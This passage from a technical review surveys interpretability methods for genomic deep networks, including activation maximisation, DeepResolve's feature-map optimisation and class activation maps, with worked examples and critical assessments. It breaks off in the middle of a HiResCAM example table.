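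In image networks, the plain search also tends to produce fine-grained noise like that in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the usual remedy of applying random transformations to the image after each step, typically small shifts, rotations or changes of scale. A pattern then survives only if it still excites the network after being transformed. The genomic studies below relied mainly on the penalty and on tidying up the grid after the search.

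### Half an A and half a G

The search lets each input value vary continuously, which suits pixels because they can be any shade of grey. A position in DNA holds exactly one base, so the search may end with a column that is half A and half G, which no molecule can match and which did not appear in the training data.

Such a column can excite a channel that no real base excites. Suppose that, at one position, the layers together compute *x*(A) − ReLU(*x*(A) − *x*(G)). The result is 1 − 1 = 0 for A and also 0 for C, G and T, but it is 0.5 for a mixture of half A and half G. The search would return this mixture as the input that most excites the channel, although no real DNA does.

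Even a harmless mixture of bases is easy to misread when an optimised grid is drawn as a sequence logo, because it looks the same as a motif from a database. Equal shares of A and G in a database motif mean that each base occurs in half of the known binding sites, whereas in an optimised grid they mean only that this combination raised the activation most for a given penalty.

### Binding sites

In *Deep Motif*, Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016) applied the method to transcription factors. They trained a separate convolutional network on each of 108 ChIP-seq datasets of 101-base sequences from a leukaemia cell line. They then searched for the input that maximised each network's output for the binding-site class, rather than the activation of a single channel. They argued that motifs built from high-scoring windows depend on the particular test sequences, while an optimised input represents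 the whole class.

Every entry of the grid started at 0.25. After the search, they clipped the entries to between 0 and 1 and converted the result to a position weight matrix. They acknowledged that the grid was unlike the one-hot data the network had trained on, but considered the results promising. (The published formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would reward large entries. This is probably a slip of notation.)

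JASPAR had motifs for 57 of the 108 factors. Lanchantin and colleagues took the most informative stretch of each optimised grid for these factors, and 36 of the 57 matched a JASPAR motif. But their cutoff was a q-value of 0.5, at which up to half the matches may be false. In a second test, 29 of the 57 generated motifs outscored the JASPAR version on most of the bound test sequences. That test left out unbound sequences, so it doesn't measure how specific the generated motifs are.

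In *Deep Motif Dashboard* (2016), Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues compared convolutional, recurrent and combined convolutional-recurrent networks on the same data.

| Network | Average AUC | Optimised inputs matching the factor's motif, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.902 | 19 |
| Recurrent | 0.876 | 11 |
| Combined | 0.925 | 13 |

The combined network predicted best but produced fewer recognisable motifs than the convolutional one, so, as with first-layer logos, clearer motifs did not mean a better model. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the combined network also models how motifs depend on each other, which a comparison with single motifs would miss. In a later and much larger test, an improved version of the method still found the known motif in only 147 of 422 binding experiments.

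Unlike filter logos, this method can show patterns wider than any filter. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* describes a search for an input that excites all three outputs of a network trained on mouse tissues. The resulting sequence was full of CTCF motifs. Short additions next to the familiar 20-base motif resembled the second part of a longer CTCF motif of 33 or 34 bases, although the first-layer filters are only 9 bases wide. A search for an input specific to embryonic stem cells produced the motifs of OCT4/SOX2 and KLF4, factors that help these cells keep their ability to turn into other types. The starting values were critical, and some searches did not converge, so the published sequences may not be the best ones.

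### Histone marks

DNA in cells is wound around proteins called histones, which carry chemical marks that affect whether nearby genes are active. *DeepChrome* (Singh, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2016) trained networks to predict from these marks whether a gene's activity is above or below the median. The input is a 5 by 100 grid of measurements rather than a DNA sequence, and covers five marks in 100 consecutive windows of 100 bases around the start of the gene. The measurements are continuous, so fractions in the optimised grid are not a problem.

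They trained one network for each of 56 cell types, with an average AUC of 0.80. They started each search from a random grid. After the search, they set negative entries to zero, divided every entry by the largest and counted the windows above 0.25 for each mark. They called a mark influential if it had more such windows than the average mark.

For high activity, the marks H3K4me3 and H3K36me3 were both influential in 47 of the 56 cell types. H3K4me3 is typical of the regions where genes start, and H3K36me3 is typical of genes the cell is reading. For low activity, two repressive marks, H3K9me3 and H3K27me3, were both influential in 50 cell types. Singh and colleagues cite laboratory work from 2014 in which these two marks occurred together and cooperated in silencing genes.

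The roles of the individual marks agree with what biologists already knew, and they recur across so many separately trained networks that an accident is unlikely. The evidence that the pictures reveal combinations of marks is weaker. If a network only added up the evidence from each mark separately, the best input would still contain every mark that raises the score. Two marks appearing in the same optimised grid therefore don't show that the network treats them as a pair.

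### The second layer of DeepSEA

DeepMotif and DeepChrome visualise a network's outputs. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (Liu, Zeng and Gifford, 2019) applies the same method to channels inside a network. It visualises all 480 channels in the second convolutional layer of DeepSEA, each of which responds to a stretch of 51 bases.

They started from real DNA instead of random numbers. For each channel, they found the ten training fragments that excited it most and improved each one by gradient steps with a penalty. They then removed small entries and rescaled each column to add up to 1. The pictures of 218 channels (45%) matched a known JASPAR motif at a q-value below 0.005, a far stricter cutoff than DeepMotif's.

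Some channels contained one motif and others several. Channel 280 combined motifs for GATA1, MYOD1 and GATA2, and channel 77 had an NFY motif followed by its reverse complement. This fits Koo and Eddy's finding that networks with small pooling windows tend to assemble whole motifs after the first layer.

For channel 179, the search produced the motif of the factor REST from some starting fragments and its reverse complement from others. Both represent the same binding site, but a single search would have shown only one of them, without indicating that the other existed. This omission would have mattered more if the channel had responded to two unrelated motifs.

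Starting from real fragments keeps the search close to DNA that the network can handle, but it also makes the pictures depend more on the data. A fragment that strongly excites a channel probably already contains the channel's motif, so some of the 218 matches may come more from the starting DNA than from the optimisation.

### Do the pictures take the same path as real inputs?

Matches with JASPAR don't show whether the pictures explain how a network handles real inputs. The most direct test comes from image recognition, in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The paper first shows that someone with access to a network can alter it to display arbitrary visualisations while barely changing its accuracy, in one case from 69.1% to 68.7%. Few people who study their own networks need to worry about sabotage, but the rest of the paper concerns ordinary networks.

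The check is whether an optimised picture of a cat excites roughly the same channels on its way through the network as a photograph of a cat. If it reaches the "cat" output through different channels, it reveals little about how the network recognises cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, a standard image classifier. They optimised inputs for its last layer, where each unit stands for one known class, so it was clear what the pictures should show.

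In each layer, they measured how similarly two inputs excite the network by ranking the activations for each and correlating the ranks. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for photographs paired with optimised pictures of their own class. If *s* stands for the average similarity, the result for a layer is

(*s*(picture, photo) − *s*(different classes)) / (*s*(same class) − *s*(different classes)).

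A value of 1 means that the network processes the picture like another photograph of the same class, and 0 means that it processes the picture like a photograph of a different class. The comparison used ten randomly chosen classes with ten optimised pictures each, and excluded photographs that the network misclassified.

The value stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for a photograph of a cat and an optimised image of a cat were about as similar as those for a cat and a pizza. It rose only in the last third, and even there, similar activations don't prove that the two inputs took the same path through the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

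Geirhos and colleagues expect some difference in the early layers, because an optimised picture has unnatural colours and textures. They object to the difference in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects, because an optimised picture of a cat should at least have a cat's paws and ears.

A reviewer asked whether the pictures fail only because they are unusual inputs. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two reference values with photographs from two other collections, one made up entirely of classes the network had never seen. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from these collections still excited the network in much more similar ways than a photograph and an optimised picture did. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't disrupt the processing. But the reference values compare unfamiliar photographs with each other,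 not with familiar ones, so the control doesn't show how similar the network's responses to a normal input and a strange one should be. The optimised pictures may also be far stranger than anything in either collection.

A picture that passes the check could still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training data in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The network would process this picture much like a photograph, but the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. In genomics, the picture might show a convincing motif in GC-rich DNA for a channel that responds only to the G and C.

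### How little a maximum reveals

Better optimisation might produce pictures that pass the check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what even a perfect search could guarantee. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. They assume the viewer sees the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, *f*max and *f*min, and knows both values. The viewer then predicts the unit's response to every other input using any rule, including human judgement.

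One rule needs no picture at all. Always guessing halfway between *f*min and *f*max is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no other rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule and every function *f*, there is a function *f*′ of the same kind, with the same visualisation, for which the rule's largest error is at least

(*f*max − *f*min) / 2.

The proof needs only very simple units, with a single input *x* and an activation that is lowest at *x* = 0 and highest at *x* = 1. One such unit computes ReLU(2*x* − 1), which stays at 0 until *x* reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1. Another computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2*x*), which climbs to 1 by *x* = 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the visualisation, but at *x* = 0.5 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so any prediction for that input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

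How much a viewer can learn depends on what else the viewer knows about the unit:

| Known about the unit | What the visualisation guarantees |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is part of a neural network, made of straight pieces, or monotonic | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex | The error may still be a quarter of the range |
| It changes no faster than a known rate *L* | Nothing better if 2(*f*max − *f*min) is at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs |
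| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant | Exact prediction in some cases, nothing better in the worst |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Exact prediction |

In the first two rows, the viewer can't even be sure whether the response to a new input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained networks contain units that mislead a viewer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce, but they leave the frequency as an open problem. Some evidence suggests that such units are not overwhelmingly common. In earlier experiments that they discuss, people who saw a unit's visualisations could tell better than chance which of two photographs excited it strongly, although photographs worked better than optimised pictures as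 explanations. Geirhos and colleagues answer that the viewers' intuition happened to suit those units, and that nobody can tell in advance when it will. They are right that this rules out a guarantee, but the experiments still give some support to a researcher who only wants a useful hint. That support is limited because viewers had an easy choice, between a photograph that excited the unit extremely strongly and one that excited it extremely weakly.

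The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found tentative support for this in 84 units of Inception-V1. People understood a unit's pictures better when the first steps of the search ran in a straighter line (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the turns and the interpretability score). A measure of straightness over the whole search did not correlate with interpretability.

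### The defence, and a newer method

Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise combining it with real examples that excite the same unit. They studied only two networks and note that results for others might differ.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with matching to real images. The method first collects real image patches that strongly excite the chosen unit. It then adjusts an artificial image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for the real patches. To compare two distributions, it sorts each channel's activations by size and matches them in order. It also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that the image for a unit that detects birds' beaks doesn't include grass that often appears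 with them. People in a user study found the results easier to understand than those of older methods, although complex spatial arrangements still cause problems.

This addresses the weakness that Geirhos and colleagues found, because it forces the picture to excite the earlier layers roughly as real images do. Because VITAL is designed to produce that similarity, a good result on their check would be weaker evidence for it than for a method that is not. The theorem also leaves room for doubt, since many different functions are compatible with the same few typical inputs, just as they are with a single maximum.

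### What carries over to DNA

The argument behind the theorem also applies to inputs other than images, such as DNA sequences. The GTG filter with a bias of −2 gives 1 for GTG and 0 for AAA. A version with a bias of −1 and half the output gives the same values, so a viewer who sees only the best and worst sequences can't tell the two filters apart. They differ on GTC, which has one wrong base and gets 0 from the first filter and 0.5 from the second. In biological terms, the first channel responds only to a perfect binding site, while the second also responds, more weakly, to a site with one mismatch. Min and colleagues' logos would show the difference because they depend on the bias.

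First-layer filters avoid this problem because, before ReLU, each one is a weighted sum, and the penalised search returns its weights, as in the worked example. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar observation about weighted sums in general. The problem remains for deeper channels, the ones for which biologists need the method.

It is unclear whether the finding about separate processing paths applies to genomic networks. Geirhos and colleagues tested only Inception-V1, and none of the genomic studies above compare optimised and real inputs layer by layer. The results may be worse for DNA, because fractional bases differ more from a genomic network's training data than odd colours do from an image network's. But DeepSEA has only three convolutional layers in which the paths could diverge, and a short motif is much simpler than a cat. The test would be easy to adapt by comparing real CTCF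 sites with an input optimised for CTCF binding, provided the comparison ignored the motif's position in the sequence.

DNA also allows a test that takes less work and has no close equivalent for photographs. Replacing each column of an optimised grid with the base that has the largest value gives a sequence that could exist in a cell. If the activation collapses for this sequence, it depended on mixtures of bases. If it stays high, the channel at least responds to the DNA in the picture, and a laboratory could synthesise that DNA and measure whether the protein binds it.

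## Optimising the feature map instead of the input

A search for the ideal input has to work through every layer of the network, and it can produce mixtures of bases that no DNA contains. *Visualizing Feature Maps in Deep Neural Networks using DeepResolve* (Liu and Gifford, 2017) proposed a method, DeepResolve, that instead searches for the feature maps at an intermediate layer that give a chosen output its highest score. The search ignores the layers below that one, so it does not construct a sequence.

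DeepResolve produces a score for each channel rather than a picture of DNA, so users still need a filter logo or an optimised input to see what each channel detects. The method is meant to show how the later layers combine the channels, which matters to biologists because the rules for combining motifs may reveal how a gene is controlled. Liu and colleagues extended it in 2019, in the paper where they also drew the second-layer channels of DeepSEA.

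### The search

Let *H* stand for all the feature maps of the chosen layer, with *K* channels and *W* positions. DeepResolve looks for the *H* that maximises

*S*(*H*) − *λ*‖*H*‖²,

where *S* is the score of the chosen output before the network converts it into a probability, and ‖*H*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. This is the same penalised objective as in activation maximisation, with the feature maps in place of the input.

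DeepResolve then averages each channel over its positions to get an importance score,

*φ*(*k*) = (1/*W*) Σ *H*(*k*, *i*),

where the sum runs over the positions *i* = 1 to *W*. A positive score means that the channel raises the output, a negative score means that it lowers it, and a score near zero means that it has little effect. Liu and colleagues average over positions because motifs can occur almost anywhere in a training sequence, so the exact position of a high entry usually carries little information.

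A single search may find only one of several good solutions, so DeepResolve repeats it from random starting maps (ten times in the tests on artificial data). It gives more weight to the runs that reach a higher output, then calculates the variance of each channel's importance score across the runs. A low variance means the channel always has the same effect, while a high variance suggests its effect depends on the activity of other channels.

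To decide which variances count as high, the 2019 version fits one, two or three bell curves to the variances of all the channels, using a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of curves. It labels channels in the group with the lowest variances additive or unimportant, and the rest non-additive.

### Two channels by hand

Suppose that the layer has only two channels and one position, so *H* consists of two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and let *λ* = 0.5. If the later layers compute *S* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, the search maximises

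*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.5(*h*₁² + *h*₂²).

The slope in each direction is 1 − *h*, which is zero at *h* = 1. Every run ends at (1, 1), whatever its starting point.

Now let *S* = |*h*₁ − *h*₂|. If each channel is either on (1) or off (0), *S* is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one channel is on and 0 otherwise. A network can compute *S* with two ReLU units, as ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂) + ReLU(*h*₂ − *h*₁). A run that starts at (0.3, 0.1) with a step size of 0.1 moves to (0.37, −0.01), then to (0.433, −0.109), and ends at (1, −1). A run that starts at (0.1, 0.3) ends at (−1, 1). The channel that starts higher ends at 1, and the other ends at −1.

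The table shows the results for four scoring rules, assuming that half of the runs start with each channel ahead.

| Score *S* | Runs end at | Mean of each channel | Variance of each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ + *h*₂ | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| *h*₁ − *h*₂ | (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| \|*h*₁ − *h*₂\| | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| the larger of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

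For XOR, the plain mean makes both channels look irrelevant. When a non-additive channel changes sign between runs, Liu and colleagues therefore average only its positive scores, which gives 1 for both channels here. The 2017 version used the largest score instead.

The last row shows that a high variance doesn't always mean XOR. A network that takes the larger of two channels responds when either one is on, but the results still vary between runs. The signs help tell the two cases apart, because only XOR drives the weaker channel below zero.

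### Why AND looks like OR

A biologist would often like to know whether two motifs must both be present or whether either is enough. DeepResolve usually can't tell. Consider a network that answers yes whenever *S* is above zero:

- AND: *S* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.5, which is positive only if both channels are on.
- OR: *S* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.5, which is positive if at least one is on.

The two rules differ only in the constant, which doesn't affect the location of the maximum, so every run ends at (1, 1) in both cases. Liu and Gifford encountered this problem with a network trained on four classes of sequence, two defined by AND and two by OR. The method highlighted all the right patterns, but the difference between the rules was not obvious. They attribute this to the output being higher when both patterns are present, even under OR.

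XOR behaves differently because no weighted sum plus a constant can produce it. In any such sum, the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two can't both be positive while the last two are both negative.

Liu and colleagues use "additive" in an unusual sense that includes AND, OR and NOT. If two transcription factors can bind only together, a biologist would call that a strong interaction, but if the network represents it as an AND, DeepResolve labels both channels additive.

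### Tests on planted patterns

Liu and Gifford first tested XOR alone. They planted the patterns CGCTTG and CAGATG in 40,000 random sequences of 200 bases and labelled a sequence positive if it contained exactly one of them. The network had 32 filters, each 8 bases wide, and reached an AUC of 0.909. In all ten runs, the channels for the two patterns had opposite signs. If the channels were unrelated and their signs random, the probability of this would be about 1 in 1,024.

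Liu and colleagues then combined XOR with AND. A positive sequence had to contain CAGGTC and exactly one of GCTCAT and CGCTTG. The dataset had 100,000 sequences with planted patterns and 20,000 random ones, which were negative. The network had one convolutional layer, again with 32 filters of 8 bases, and reached an AUC of 0.985 on held-out sequences. DeepResolve correctly labelled the main channels for GCTCAT and CGCTTG non-additive and those for CAGGTC additive. The channels for GCTCAT and CGCTTG again tended to have opposite signs.

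For comparison, Liu and colleagues applied DeepLIFT and two versions of saliency to two sequences that the network had classified correctly. All three methods score the bases of a single sequence. The first sequence was positive and contained CAGGTC and GCTCAT. The methods highlighted both patterns but couldn't show the third pattern, CGCTTG, because the sequence didn't contain it. The second sequence was negative and contained all three patterns. DeepLIFT scored all three patterns positively and the saliency methods scored them all negatively, so neither result distinguished XOR from AND.

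The negative scores for GCTCAT and CGCTTG are reasonable, because removing either pattern would make the second sequence positive. A negative score for CAGGTC is harder to defend, since every positive sequence contains it. In any case, scores for one sequence can't show a rule that only appears when several sequences are compared.

*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) introduces Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), a method for making such comparisons. DFIM mutates one motif in a sequence and measures how much the scores of the other motifs change. It recovered the planted interactions in simulated DNA and found interactions between motifs up to 75 bases apart in models of real binding.

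The artificial data also gave a reason to be cautious about DeepResolve's scores. In the AND and OR test, channel 28 received a high importance score, although its filter had almost no clear pattern and matched nothing that Liu and Gifford had planted. They interpret the channel as a feature that the model relies on but that is unrelated to the true rule, and suggest that such channels could make a network vulnerable to misleading inputs. The high score could equally be an artefact of the search. Silencing the channel and measuring the change in accuracy would have helped to decide between these explanations, but they do not report doing so.

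### Outputs that share patterns

DeepResolve can also compare the outputs of a network that predicts several things at once. Liu and colleagues tested this on four classes of artificial sequence:

| Class | Planted patterns | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GATA and CAGATG | 0.968 |
| 2 | TCAT and CAGATG | 0.967 |
| 3 | GATA and TCAT | 0.979 |
| 4 | CGCTTG | 0.994 |

Each sequence belonged to only one class, so the labels did not show that classes 1, 2 and 3 shared patterns. A common way to compare outputs is to correlate their weights in the last layer. This failed here, giving strongly negative correlations between classes 1 and 3 and between classes 2 and 3, although each pair shared a pattern.

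The network had learned to classify partly by elimination. CAGATG is evidence for class 1 and against class 3, so its importance scores for the two classes have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues therefore set negative importance scores to zero before calculating the correlation between two classes. This gave the three related pairs a higher similarity than any pair that included class 4.

A simplified calculation shows why this works. Assume that each of the four patterns has one channel, that the other 28 channels are unused, and that each class's own patterns score 1 and the others −1. The correlation between classes 1 and 3 is then 0, as if they had nothing in common. Setting the negative scores to zero raises it to 0.47.

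Liu and Gifford point out that a network might do well by ruling out the other classes, without learning much about the class it is supposed to recognise. They recommend adding random negative sequences that contain none of the patterns, so that elimination is no longer enough.

### The 422 binding experiments

The largest test on real data used 422 ChIP-seq experiments on transcription factors with a single known motif in JASPAR. Liu and colleagues trained a separate network for each experiment, with 16 filters of 25 bases, global max-pooling (which keeps only each filter's highest score in the sequence) and one fully connected layer. The average AUC was 0.937. They ranked the 16 filters of each network by importance and used Tomtom to check whether the top-ranked ones matched the known motif.

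They compared DeepResolve with DeepLIFT and saliency, which they applied to the filters instead of the input and averaged over all the positive training sequences. They also included DeepMotif's input search, which they improved by adding random starts. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, shows how many matches irrelevant filters would produce if their P-values were random and independent.

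| Method | Top filter matches, P < 0.05 | One of top five matches, P < 0.05 | One of top five matches, P < 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 418 | 421 | 421 |
| DeepResolve | 407 | 421 | 422 |
| Saliency × activation | 393 | 420 | 420 |
| Saliency | 377 | 420 | 420 |
| Enhanced DeepMotif | 89 | 147 | 343 |
| Expected by chance | 21 | 95 | 409 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that DeepResolve found the motif among the top five filters in all 422 experiments, but that result uses the cutoff of 0.5, at which five irrelevant filters would succeed in about 409. The first column is much more informative, and there DeepResolve did better than both saliency methods and slightly worse than DeepLIFT. When Liu and colleagues compared how highly the methods ranked the best-matching filter, DeepResolve was significantly better than saliency and did not differ significantly from DeepLIFT. It achieved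 this without any input sequences, which is an advantage if the training data are unavailable.

The test was easy, however. Every positive sequence was centred on the known motif, and the negatives were shuffled versions of the positives that kept the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of bases but destroyed the motif. A network could therefore do well by learning only the motif. Koo and Eddy found that wide filters and global pooling also encourage single filters to learn whole motifs. If several of the 16 filters learned the motif, even a poor ranking would put one of them near the top, and the comparison doesn't include a random ranking.

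The same design explains most of DeepMotif's poor result. DeepResolve, DeepLIFT and saliency choose from filters that training has already shaped into motifs, whereas DeepMotif has to build a motif from scratch. The gap between 407 and 89 is evidence that these filters contain motifs, but it is weak evidence of how well DeepResolve measures their importance.

The match rate also varies with the network. Liu and Gifford ran an earlier version of the test on 200-base sequences, using a network with 128 filters and two fully connected layers. In that test, DeepResolve's top filter matched the known motif in 345 experiments, compared with 338 for gradients multiplied by activations and 329 for Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition.

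DeepResolve classified 420 of the 422 networks as purely additive. This result describes what the networks learned from this task, and Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding from it that the logic of binding by a single factor is mostly additive and that rules such as XOR are unlikely. One motif was enough to separate the positives from the negatives, so learning interactions would have done little to improve the networks' predictions. The label "additive" would also include motifs that work only in combination.

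### Artefacts

Liu and colleagues checked the most important quarter of the filters (1,688) for artefacts. They counted a filter as an artefact if it did not match the known motif even at P < 0.5 and its activation on positive sequences was in the lowest quarter. DeepResolve had 67 such filters (4%), compared with 35 for saliency and 12 for DeepLIFT.

They argue that the number is small and that every method produces artefacts. But the definition is lenient, because about half of all irrelevant filters would match at P < 0.5 by chance and not be counted. The definition also leaves out filters that respond strongly to positive sequences without matching the motif. Liu and colleagues say these could reflect either overfitting or real patterns that the known motif doesn't cover.

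DeepResolve's count is probably higher because its search can give a high score to a filter that has a large weight but hardly responds to real DNA. If the later layers compute a weighted sum, each channel's score equals its weight divided by 2*λ*. This score measures how much the channel would affect the output if it were active, but not whether it ever is. DeepLIFT uses real sequences and takes the filter's response to them into account.

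Another possible error comes from channels that become less active when a pattern is present. If such a channel also has a negative effect on the output, the pattern raises the output, but DeepResolve's summary records it as lowering the output. Liu and colleagues examined the filters in all 422 networks and found more information in the positive weights than in the negative ones. They conclude that this combination is uncommon.

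### The outputs of DeepSEA

DeepSEA is a more demanding case because it has 919 outputs. Liu and colleagues optimised the 480 feature maps that enter its third convolutional layer and calculated the similarity of every pair of outputs as they had in the four-class test.

Many of the resulting clusters made biological sense. Some grouped the same factor across cell types, or different factors in the same cell type. Others contained proteins known to work together, such as SMC3 and RAD21, or to compete, such as ELK1 and GABP. Two pairs, c-Fos with JunD and KAP1 with ZNF263, had similar importance scores even though their labels were poorly correlated and some of the data came from different cell types.

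They also compared the factors and histone marks with the DNase accessibility outputs of 125 cell types. CTCF and H3K27ac, a mark typical of active DNA, were among those similar to many accessibility outputs. Those with many negative correlations were mostly known repressors and repressive marks, including EZH2, SUZ12 and H3K27me3.

These results show that the importance scores contain biological information that the label correlations miss, but they do not show that the proteins interact. For example, c-Fos and JunD are both part of AP-1 complexes, so a network that recognises the AP-1 motif can use it for both outputs. Two outputs could also be similar because both depend on GC content. Liu and colleagues highlight clusters that agree with earlier research but do not report how often equally similar outputs have no known relationship, which a biologist looking for new partners would need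 to know.

The paper describes DeepSEA, too, as mainly additive, with a few exceptions. The number of exceptions is uncertain because the paper gives the same figure of two, in the same words, for DeepSEA and for the 422 separate networks. It adds that XOR might be hard to learn from DeepSEA's training data, since most sequences are negative for any one output.

### Feature maps that no DNA can produce

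Although ReLU never outputs a negative number, Liu and colleagues allow negative entries in DeepResolve's feature maps to separate channels that lower the output from channels that have no effect. With *S* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, a search limited to non-negative values would end at (1, 0), and the second channel would look unused. The worked example suggests that negative entries also help distinguish XOR from the rule that takes the larger of the two channels, because under the same limit both would end at (1, 0) or (0, 1).

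However, the search explores values that never occurred in training. Suppose the later layers compute |*h*₁|. On real DNA, *h*₁ is never negative, so |*h*₁| equals *h*₁ and the channel is additive. But runs that start below zero end at −1 and the others end at 1, so the variance of the final values is high and DeepResolve would wrongly label the channel non-additive. Repeating the search without negative values would expose this error, but the published tests do not include such a check.

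Even a map without negative entries may be one that no input can produce. For example, the GTG filter can't have a 1 at two neighbouring positions, because the same base would have to be both T and G. The search treats every entry as independent, so it may fill the whole map with high values. This is less of a problem after pooling, and it disappears with global max-pooling, where each channel has only one entry. The 422 networks were therefore an easier case in this respect than DeepSEA, whose maps keep many positions.

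Averaging over positions removes further information. If a motif raises the output near the middle of a sequence and lowers it near the ends, its average score may be close to zero. A list of channel scores also doesn't show rules about the distance between two motifs, although the full feature maps may still contain them.

Liu and colleagues found that changing *λ* from 0.3 to 2.8 altered the size of the scores but did not substantially change the ranking of the channels. The step size made little difference within a reasonable range. They suggest choosing *λ* so that the optimised maps are about as large overall as the average map for real sequences. This keeps the size realistic, but the combination of active channels may still be unrealistic.

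The choice of layer matters more. Liu and colleagues recommend a layer whose channels detect patterns about as long as a motif and which is close to the output, because each additional non-linear layer in between makes the search less stable. In a network with a single convolutional layer, that layer meets both conditions, but in deeper networks the two conflict. For DeepSEA, the compromise still leaves a convolutional layer and a fully connected layer between the optimised maps and the output.

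*Deep learning for inferring transcription factor binding sites* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2020) lists the difficulty of measuring a filter's importance as one of the main drawbacks of filter logos. DeepResolve measures this importance, but ranking filters does not combine partial motifs into whole ones.

### Later tests of interactions

Later researchers have mostly cited DeepResolve as background to their own methods. In *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework*, Chen and Capra (2020) object that its artificial rules had no biological motivation and were simpler than most proposed arrangements of binding sites in enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control genes from a distance. They simulated 12 arrangements based on real motifs, including clusters of one factor or several, and groups with fixed spacing and orientation.

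Chen and Capra's negative sequences contained the same motifs in shuffled positions, so the network had to learn the arrangements as well as the motifs. It reached an average AUC of 0.999. They then grouped the binding sites by their influence on the channels of the second-to-last layer, which assigned 85.1% of the sites to the right arrangement. The network failed to learn the arrangements accurately when the negatives were unsuitable. This supports the suspicion that the networks in the 422 binding experiments did not need to learn interactions because their negatives were shuffled DNA.

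*A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features* (Ullah and Ben-Hur, 2021) points out that DeepResolve also does not explicitly identify which channels interact with each other, only which channels take part in an interaction. In the artificial tests, the partners were obvious from their opposite signs. With dozens of non-additive channels, someone would have to compare every pair across the runs, and ten runs might not be enough to rule out coincidences. Ullah and Ben-Hur instead read pairs of motifs from attention weights and test them against background sequences.

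Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, note that methods for finding interactions have lacked thorough testing. Their simulated datasets contain 40, 60 or 80 interacting pairs of motifs. In positive sequences, the two motifs of a pair lie 8 to 15 bases apart, while in negative sequences, all motifs are at least 40 bases apart. They evaluate attention-based methods and do not discuss DeepResolve, which would probably do badly on this benchmark because the rule is a form of AND that depends on distance. DeepResolve's variance across runs does not reveal AND, and averaging over positions removes the distance.

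Nagai and colleagues do not mention DeepResolve in their 2026 review either. The methods they list for studying interactions include DFIM, mutating two positions at once, and second-order gradients, which measure how the effect of one base changes with another. These methods all start from actual sequences, so they can miss rules that the chosen sequences do not reveal, but they do not depend on feature maps that no DNA could produce.

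## Class activation maps on medical images and omics data

A class activation map can show which part of a particular sequence or image led to a prediction, which DeepResolve can't do because it finds its feature maps without any input. It combines the feature maps that one real input produces, usually in the last convolutional layer, into a single heat map for a chosen class. Researchers then enlarge the heat map and lay it over the input. Medical imaging is a good place to test these maps because radiologists can outline the area where a disease is visible.

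### From feature maps to a heat map

The original method, CAM, comes from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) and needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and one fully connected layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those averages. If *A*(*k*, *i*) is the activation of channel *k* at position *i*, and *w*(*k*) is the channel's weight for the chosen class, the heat map is

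*M*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*k*) · *A*(*k*, *i*),

where the sum runs over the channels. The average of *M* over all positions equals the class score minus the bias, so the map simply divides the score among the positions.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) extended the idea to networks with other endings. It replaces the weight *w*(*k*) with an average gradient. The gradient *g*(*k*, *i*) measures how fast the class score rises as the activation of channel *k* at position *i* increases. Grad-CAM averages it over all *N* positions, multiplies the whole feature map by the result, adds up the channels and applies ReLU:

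*L*(*i*) = ReLU(Σ *α*(*k*) · *A*(*k*, *i*)), with *α*(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ *g*(*k*, *i*).

The averaging loses any difference between positions in how the network uses a channel. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, therefore leave it out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation position by position and then adds up the channels:

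*H*(*i*) = Σ *g*(*k*, *i*) · *A*(*k*, *i*).

If a network has a single feature map with two positions, followed by one fully connected layer with weights 3 and −1 and no bias, the gradients equal the weights.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
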